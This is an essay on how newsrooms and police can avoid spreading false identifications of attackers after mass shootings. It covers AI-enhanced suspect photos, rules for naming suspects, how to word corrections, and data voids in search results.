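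A picture said to show the gunman in the In-N-Out shooting was probably altered with AI. Tuquero (2026), in *Alleged images of In-N-Out gunman Chad Williams have signs of AI manipulation*, found what looked like a lower-quality version shared on Facebook and Reddit on the day of the shooting. In both versions the man held the weapon the same way, with a car tire and a red wall behind him and a bush in front. Social media users had apparently sharpened the lower-quality picture with an AI tool, which added detail that was not in the original. A detection program flagged distorted hands on the rifle, and two computer scientists at Northwestern University pointed to ripples in the wall and the odd way the forearms met the weapon.

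These flaws suggest that software altered the picture, but they don't show whether the face was wrong. Better evidence came on August 3, when ABC News published a photograph that it attributed to the College of Southern Idaho, where the gunman had studied in 2022 and 2023 (ABC7 New York, *What we know about the In-N-Out Burger shooting suspect*, 2026). An unnamed law enforcement source confirmed to ABC that the photograph showed him. Tuquero found that his features did not match those in the viral picture. The mismatch isn't proof on its own, because the photograph may be a few years old and comparing strangers' faces by eye is unreliable. Tuquero also doesn't identify who took the poorer picture, so it is unclear whether it showed the gunman at all.

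The word "enhanced" alone should have made an editor stop. Crediting an X user shows readers where a paper found a picture, but not whether anybody checked it. The Post could have asked the user for the original file and the photographer's name, or asked the police, whose spokesman still could not confirm the picture two days after the shooting. Readers would have lost little by waiting, because the gunman was dead and nobody was looking for him. The Associated Press had a real alternative, a bystander's video that showed a gunman from a distance.

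### A mugshot that the paper already had

About six weeks later, on September 16, the Post's X account shared another altered picture, this time of a Minnesota woman whose mugshot had gone viral after a shoplifting arrest because she looked like the singer Jennifer Lopez. Lead Stories obtained the real mugshot from the sheriff's office (*Fact Check*, 2026). The version on X looked more like Lopez and left out the woman's lip and nose piercings.

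The Post's article carried the real mugshot, but its X account used the altered one. Lead Stories says the Post altered the image but doesn't explain how it knows. The arrest had nothing to do with a crisis, but as in the Idaho case, the result was a correct name attached to a partly invented face. The episode shows that a newsroom needs to check its social media posts as carefully as its articles, since many people will see only the post.

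### Rules for pictures

In August 2023 the Associated Press told its journalists not to use generative AI to add or remove anything in a photograph. That rule would not have kept out the Idaho picture, because somebody outside the newsroom had altered it. The agency also told staff not to distribute AI-generated images they suspected of depicting events falsely, but this rule works only if somebody becomes suspicious.

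A guide from the American Press Institute recommends running a reverse image search on pictures from the public and being wary of screenshots. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, hoaxers circulated faked screenshots of tweets in which a Miami Herald reporter seemed to ask for pictures of dead bodies. The guide also recommends having people who can verify images on duty at all times. One trainer warned that hoaxers work "double time to fool the night and weekend crews". The Post first published the Idaho picture on a Saturday, though nobody has shown that staffing contributed to the mistake.

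Reverse image searches work well on miscaptioned photographs but often fail on AI-generated pictures. They may work on an AI-enhanced picture if the original image is still online, as it was in Idaho. The rules rest on professional judgment, and nobody seems to have compared newsrooms that follow them with newsrooms that don't.

### Whether to repeat a name

Attributing a name to an official is not much protection if the official is repeating a rumor. In 2017 a gunman killed 26 people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. A Texas congressman with no first-hand knowledge then told CNN in a live interview that he had heard the killer was Sam Hyde, the comedian whom hoaxers blame for mass shootings. Editors have to ask how a source knows something, but they have no time to do that during a live interview.

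Starbird, Dailey and colleagues (2018), in *Engage Early, Correct More*, found that journalists took part in false rumors during crises earlier than other users but were also more likely to correct them. Zeng, Dailey and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Journalism in the Age of Social Media*, describe the team's data, which covered five false rumors from the Sydney siege and the Paris attacks of November 2015. The 15,225 tweets came from 1,535 journalists' accounts (about 12% of all accounts) and 11,079 others.

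The data limit what editors can learn from this. The researchers chose rumors that had spread widely, so the sample leaves out rumors that failed to spread because newsrooms refused to repeat them. It also leaves out journalists who stayed silent. However, the coders did not count an account as a journalist's just because it called itself a news source and retweeted stories, so the anonymous "breaking news" accounts that often spread false names would mostly fall in the comparison group.

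Journalists use the word "breaking" to warn that a report could be incomplete or contain errors, but readers who take it to mean "important" would miss the warning. Northwestern University's *Beware the breaking tweet* (2020) describes a study which found that the label, which Russian trolls use as well as established media, could be feeding misinformation.

Words such as "reportedly" have a similar weakness. For Columbia Journalism Review's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Viral Content* (2015), the journalist Craig Silverman analyzed more than 1,500 articles about over 100 online rumors from the last five months of 2014. Many news organizations put a headline that declared a rumor true above an article that treated it as unverified. Many sites did little or no checking and linked to other outlets, which often only cited others. They also followed up inconsistently. Most of these rumors had nothing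 to do with violence, and newsrooms may have improved since, but journalists repeated Sunil Tripathi's name in much the same way in 2013.

### Rules for naming suspects

Most written rules on naming attackers address the fear that fame will inspire others, rather than the risk of misidentification. According to Poynter (2019), pressure for such rules began after a gunman attacked a Colorado movie theater in 2012. The parents of one victim founded the No Notoriety movement, and the CNN anchor Anderson Cooper pledged in 2015 not to say a shooter's name on air. Other journalists objected that a near-complete ban would make it harder to hold people and institutions to account.

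NPR, the American public radio network, took a middle course on naming suspects. Memmott (2019), in *Guidance Reminder*, told staff that a suspect's name need not appear in every story or more than once or twice in a broadcast. A senior editor quoted by Iowa Public Radio (2021) said that NPR names a shooter "when it's the news and we need to report". This guidance covers how often journalists repeat a correct name, but it doesn't set a standard of evidence for using a name the first time, which is what matters most to someone wrongly accused.

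A newsroom that never published an attacker's real name could make misidentification worse. In NPR's *Naming The Gunman Glorifies His Crimes* (2021), the network's public editor, who reviews its journalism on behalf of listeners, could imagine 90% of stories about a mass shooting omitting the name, but also argued that facts, including names, "are essential to dispel misinformation". The Boston case supports this argument, since naming the Tsarnaev brothers did much to end the accusations against Tripathi. Experiments on retractions also suggest that people let go of a false explanation more easily when they have a true one to replace it. Publishing a confirmed name promptly and then using it sparingly would help counter misidentification while limiting the attention given to the attacker.

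A name alone can still lead people to the wrong person, as it did with the Navy serviceman who shared the Idaho gunman's name. Newsrooms can reduce that risk by including the suspect's age, hometown and a verified photograph if they have one. The College of Southern Idaho picture would have helped. Such details give readers something to check, though nobody seems to have measured whether they prevent attacks on people with the same name.

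Minor crimes call for a stricter rule. The Associated Press no longer names suspects in brief stories about minor crimes that it doesn't expect to follow up. It also leaves out their mugshots and doesn't link to stories that identify them, according to The Week's *In 'huge departure,' Associated Press will no longer name suspects*. The agency explained that such stories stay online for years and can make it hard for people to find work, even if prosecutors later drop the charges. It said it sometimes covers these stories because they are "odd". The Lopez lookalike story fits that description, so the woman's face would probably not have appeared under this rule.

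### When and how to correct

A correction usually reaches fewer people than the mistake. After the Paris attacks, the news site Mashable tweeted a false claim and then posted the correction as a reply. Three days after the attacks, the original had 2,816 retweets and the correction had 550, according to *Too little too late* by First Draft, a group that trained journalists in verification. First Draft argued that newsrooms should debunk rumors while they are spreading instead of publishing a list of them the next day.

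Newsrooms have good reasons to hesitate before debunking a false claim. BBC journalists told First Draft's writer that an organization that debunks some stories has to debunk them all, because silence about the rest would suggest that they are true. This resembles the implied truth effect that researchers have found with warning labels. The American Press Institute's *The sound of silence strategic amplification* raises the opposite problem, that a debunk can spread the falsehood to people who had never heard it. If the falsehood is an accusation, more strangers would then learn the name of the person wrongly accused.

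A rough calculation shows when it makes sense to name the person in a correction. Let s be the share of the correction's readers who have already seen the accusation, b the share of those who believe it, and c the share of believers whom the correction persuades. Let d be the share of the remaining readers who start to suspect the person only because the correction mentioned them. Counting each changed mind equally, the correction does more good than harm if:

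s × b × c > (1 − s) × d

Suppose that 30% of those who saw the accusation believe it, the correction persuades 60% of these believers, and 2% of readers who had not seen the accusation become suspicious. The correction then helps on balance if more than 10% of its readers had already seen the accusation. These figures are only illustrative, but placement matters because it affects that share. Nearly everyone who reads a reply under the false post has seen the accusation. If only a few hundred people have seen the name, a national broadcast would reach almost entirely new people and would probably do harm.

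Early in a crisis, a newsroom can correct false claims of police confirmation without repeating the accused person's name. It can report that police have not identified a suspect, which refutes every post that claims police backing. If a particular accusation spreads widely, the newsroom can ask the accused person whether they want a public correction. Michael Mallinson gave interviews about being misidentified, but others may prefer that fewer people hear about the accusation.

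A newsroom that published the error itself has less choice. Replying to the original post leaves the accusation in circulation, while deleting the post without explanation leaves people who saw it believing the accusation. Deleting the post and publishing a correction that says what was wrong is a reasonable, though untested, way to address both problems.

### What the notice should say

*How to deal with online rumours and debunking* reports that Silverman advised journalists to tell readers "what is known and unknown" and to mark unverified stories in clear, consistent language. He also advised against attacking people who believe a rumor, because that makes them less likely to listen. He had found in his report that debunking efforts were scattered and not based on methods that research had shown to work.

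No experiment yet seems to have tested how to word a "what we do not know" notice after an attack. The nearest evidence comes from the laboratory studies of retractions and deepfake warnings, in which saying a man was innocent often worked better than calling a video fake. Although the stories and methods differed, these results are a reason to make the person the subject of the correction. "This man had nothing to do with the shooting" would be a better headline than "Viral image of shooter is AI-generated", which leaves open whether he did it.

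A notice with few facts can also fill a gap in search results. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd, whose work the American Press Institute's guide describes, use the term "data void" for a search that turns up little or nothing. Before the church shooting in Sutherland Springs, a town of about 600 people, hardly anyone had searched for its name, and the results were mostly maps and weather. After the shooting, far-right groups quickly coordinated online to link the killings to Antifa, the anti-fascist movement. A news page stating that police have named nobody, with the time of the latest update, would give search engines something accurate to show. It would also give chatbots a reliable page to find, unlike the fake Fox account or the sham Australian site.

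Researchers could test this by showing people a false accusation about a fictional attack, followed by no notice, a notice that police have named nobody, or a notice that also clears the accused man. They could then measure how many people still blame him and how many would share his name. They could also include a true early report to see whether the notice makes people doubt that too.

### When police publish a photograph

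When police publish a blurry photograph of a suspect, they hope to reach someone who knows that person. People recognize familiar faces far better than those of strangers, so the picture can help a neighbor identify the suspect even if it is useless to an amateur investigator across the country.

Suppose 10 million people see the photograph, 200 of them know the suspect, and half of those recognize him and call the police with a correct tip. If one stranger in 20,000 mistakes him for somebody else and calls, the police also receive about 500 wrong tips, so only one tip in six is right. But the correct tips all name the same man, while most of the wrong ones name different people, and officers can check each name privately. If the same people post their guesses online, they publicly accuse hundreds of innocent people. Others may then copy one of those guesses until many people seem to agree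 on it.

Releasing a photograph also gives people something to enhance. In the Kirk case, a sheriff's office reposted one of Grok's versions of the FBI's pictures. Police can't prevent enhancement by withholding pictures. The Idaho image, for example, seems to have started with a picture already on Facebook and Reddit. While a dangerous suspect is at large, the benefit of reaching people who know him will usually outweigh the risk, but there is much less reason to publish an unclear picture once he is dead or in custody.

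Some precautions would take little effort. Police could release the best original files, list the details they consider reliable, such as the flag on a T-shirt, and warn that AI versions invent facial features. They could also ask people to send names to a tip line instead of posting them. Nobody has tested whether such a request changes what people do, and some would ignore it. These precautions would at least give newsrooms and other police agencies a reason not to use an altered copy.

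### Early statements and quick denials

Newsrooms and police can publish a statement sooner than a photograph, and a statement gives people no image to alter. They can use it to say whether the danger is over, whether police have released a name, and when police will next speak. In Idaho, the Associated Press reported the day after the shooting that the suspect had shot himself, according to police. The public then knew that no suspect was at large, but people still looked for pictures of him.

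The wording of police statements matters too. If the police chief in Bend had added that any name in circulation did not come from the police, the statement would have contradicted the false post in advance. Early statements can also be wrong, as when the FBI director announced that a man was in custody for Kirk's murder. It is safer for police to describe only their own actions, such as whether they have arrested anyone or released a name.

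Denying a specific rumor has the best evidence of the three approaches, but Andrews and colleagues studied rumors about police raids and a hijacked plane, which officials could rule out more easily than a name early in a manhunt. The BBC's worry applies here too. If police deny four names and say nothing about a fifth, people may take the silence as confirmation. It would be safer for police to repeat that they have named nobody, and to clear individuals only when they are sure and the person faces threats.

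By August 3, two days after the shooting, Twin Falls police were correcting several claims about the gunman, including rumors about the Navy, and asking people to rely on verified updates, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Was Chad Williams?* (2026). On August 7 they released video that showed the gunman walking up to the drive-through window four times, according to Raza and White's *New video shows gunman shooting victims at Idaho In-N-Out Burger drive-thru* (2026). Police also described for the first time how an employee from a nearby store had distracted him on a walking trail, possibly saving others. Investigators may have needed those six days to interview witnesses and prepare the footage, but until its release people had to rely on a distant video and a sharp but altered picture.

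Police could make their corrections easier to find. *Countering False Info on Social Media in Disasters*, a paper on how emergency agencies handle false information, suggests a central website that debunks false claims. The paper draws on agencies' practice, not on controlled tests. After an attack, such a page could show the time of each police statement and whether officers had released a name. Newsrooms could check it before repeating an accusation, and people writing Community Notes could link to it in the hours before any fact-checker had published.
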